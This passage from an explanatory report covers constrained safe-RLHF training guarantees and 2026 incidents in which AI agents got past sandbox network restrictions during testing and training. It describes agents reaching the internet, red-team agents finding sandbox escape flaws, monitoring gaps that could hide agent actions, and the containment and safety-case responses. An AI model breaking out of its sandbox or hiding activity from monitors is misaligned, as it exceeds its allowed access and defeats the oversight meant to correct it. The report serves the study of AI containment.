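If the estimated margin is 0.4 and the allowance for error is 0.1, the true margin is at least 0.3. The update can reduce it by at most 0.15, so the next model is still safe. The alterations in the second step are small enough to keep the altered models within the limits too. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, every model stays within the limits throughout training.

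### Assumptions behind the proof

The developer must start with a model that meets every limit with some margin. Chen and colleagues suggest one already trained on example answers. Alpaca-7B would not qualify under a strict limit because it gave harmful responses to more than half of the evaluation prompts.

The algorithm also needs an accurate model of how evaluators' judgements depend on the underlying scores. If evaluators regularly miss a certain kind of harm, the estimated margin is too high and the guarantee no longer holds.

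Another assumption is that the limits don't conflict where several margins are small, meaning that some change to the parameters increases all of those margins at once. The assumption fails if, for example, every change that makes the model leak less private information also makes it more deceptive.

Even when this assumption holds, adding limits weakens the guarantee quickly. With one limit and the most favourable constants, the theorem guarantees a margin above $0.083\eta$. With three limits, the guaranteed margin is only about $0.0000095\eta$, and the algorithm must measure the margins accurately enough to stay above it.

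To come within about $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy, the algorithm needs a number of human judgements that grows roughly as

$$\varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\varepsilon^{-7},$$

where $d$ is now the number of trainable parameters. Chen and colleagues point out that the first term doesn't depend on $d$. But leaving out constants and logarithms, the first term is larger only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/d^5$. With eight parameters, that means an error below about 0.00003. At any practical accuracy, the second term therefore dominates, and doubling the number of parameters multiplies it by 32.

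### Results with eight trainable parameters

In their language-model test, Chen and colleagues trained eight parameters of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, and froze the rest. They simulated human judgements using scores from the Safe RLHF reward and cost models. The table shows the results over three runs.

| | ZO-LBPG | ZPGPD-HF |
|---|---|---|
| Updated models over the safety limit | None | 43.5% |
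| Smallest estimated margin | 0.025 | −0.51 |
| Final helpfulness, starting from 2.39 | 2.74 | 2.94 |

All the altered models that ZO-LBPG ran to collect data also stayed within the limit. In a separate test with six states, three actions and three limits, about two thirds of ZPGPD-HF's policies exceeded a limit, while all of ZO-LBPG's were safe.

If only the final model matters, however, a developer can save a safe model from a training run of ZPGPD-HF, the less strict method. Its safe models had an average helpfulness of 2.86, still higher than the 2.74 of ZO-LBPG's final model. Safety throughout training therefore reduced helpfulness here, and the loss is justified only if unsafe intermediate models can do harm.

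Collecting human feedback would also take a lot of people's time. Each update used 1,024 answers for the margins and 512 pairs for the gradients, with 256 simulated evaluators for each question. With one safety limit, 300 updates require about 157 million judgements. At ten seconds each, people would need about 437,000 hours to make them, just to train eight parameters. Training a billion parameters would multiply the dominant term in the bound by about $3 \times 10^{40}$.

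The guarantee limits only expected harm, so a model that meets it can still give an occasional bad answer. That may be acceptable for a chatbot in a closed training run, but for an agent that can act on outside systems, even one harmful action may be unacceptable.

### Agents that can reach outside systems

A command to delete a file is harmless if a reward model only scores it, but an agent with tools can run it. Developers intend to train such agents in a virtual environment, as in OTOI, but the environment runs on real computers. If an agent can reach the internet from there, its training has real consequences, as in SOTI.

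In August 2026, OpenAI reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had gained internet access the previous month and entered other organisations' systems. This happened during testing, not training, but a training run can put outside systems at risk in the same way.

Developers therefore put agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what the agents' commands can reach. Agents can then make mistakes that affect only the sandbox.

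According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI responded to the July incident by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also strengthened its sandboxes and expanded its monitoring. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the inference computing being monitored. Staff were to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

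### The September 2026 incident

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during a training run and sent questions to a public chatbot. Its task was to find information using only an offline copy of the web. OpenAI stopped the run and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's report on the incident.

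OpenAI also decided not to resume training that model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". A penalty can make an agent less likely to repeat an action, but it comes too late to prevent the first one. Ma and colleagues identified the same limitation in learners that discover danger only through violations.

Monitoring worked better than the restriction. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times the half hour allowed under the August rule.

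Like the guide policy of Yang, Simão and colleagues, monitoring of this kind can limit the harm only after the first violation.

### What the sandbox lacks as a safeguard

A safeguard's model can be as simple as a lower bound on braking for a car, but for a sandbox it would have to cover the effect of any code the agent might write, including code that exploits flaws nobody has found. OpenAI's safety argument for the September run relied on a model in which the agent could not reach the live internet. That model was not well-calibrated, in the sense used by Yang and colleagues.

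A valid safeguard works for any policy, but the evidence that a sandbox is secure comes mainly from attempts to break out of it. A more capable agent may escape even if today's agents cannot, and training is meant to produce more capable agents.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It reported finding no internet route that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors, but this finding covers only the attacks those agents tried.

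The evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

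These repairs also violate the assumption of a fixed safeguard in Oh and colleagues' theorem. The sandbox is not perfect in the theorem's sense either, because blocking the live internet also blocks harmless searches.

However, unlike a safeguard on a car or an aircraft, a sandbox lets the developer stop the run at any moment without causing a crash. A reliable automatic stop would therefore provide a simple backup action, but the automatic stop failed in September.

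### Safety cases for training runs

Without a proof of safety, a developer can make a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training.

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that cover reinforcement learning runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these safety cases rest on training the agent to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding agents for cheating on their tasks, test the sandbox with models from the training runs, and keep records that nobody can alter.

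Several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. This rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer quickly acknowledged the alert in that run.

A safety case states its assumptions, so a developer can check them and see which one failed. In September, OpenAI's case assumed that the agent could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was false, but the second held. Writing an assumption down does not make it more likely to be true, however. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

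OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) stated that the company should train its most advanced models without live internet access and not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

OpenAI later proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any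 safety incident.
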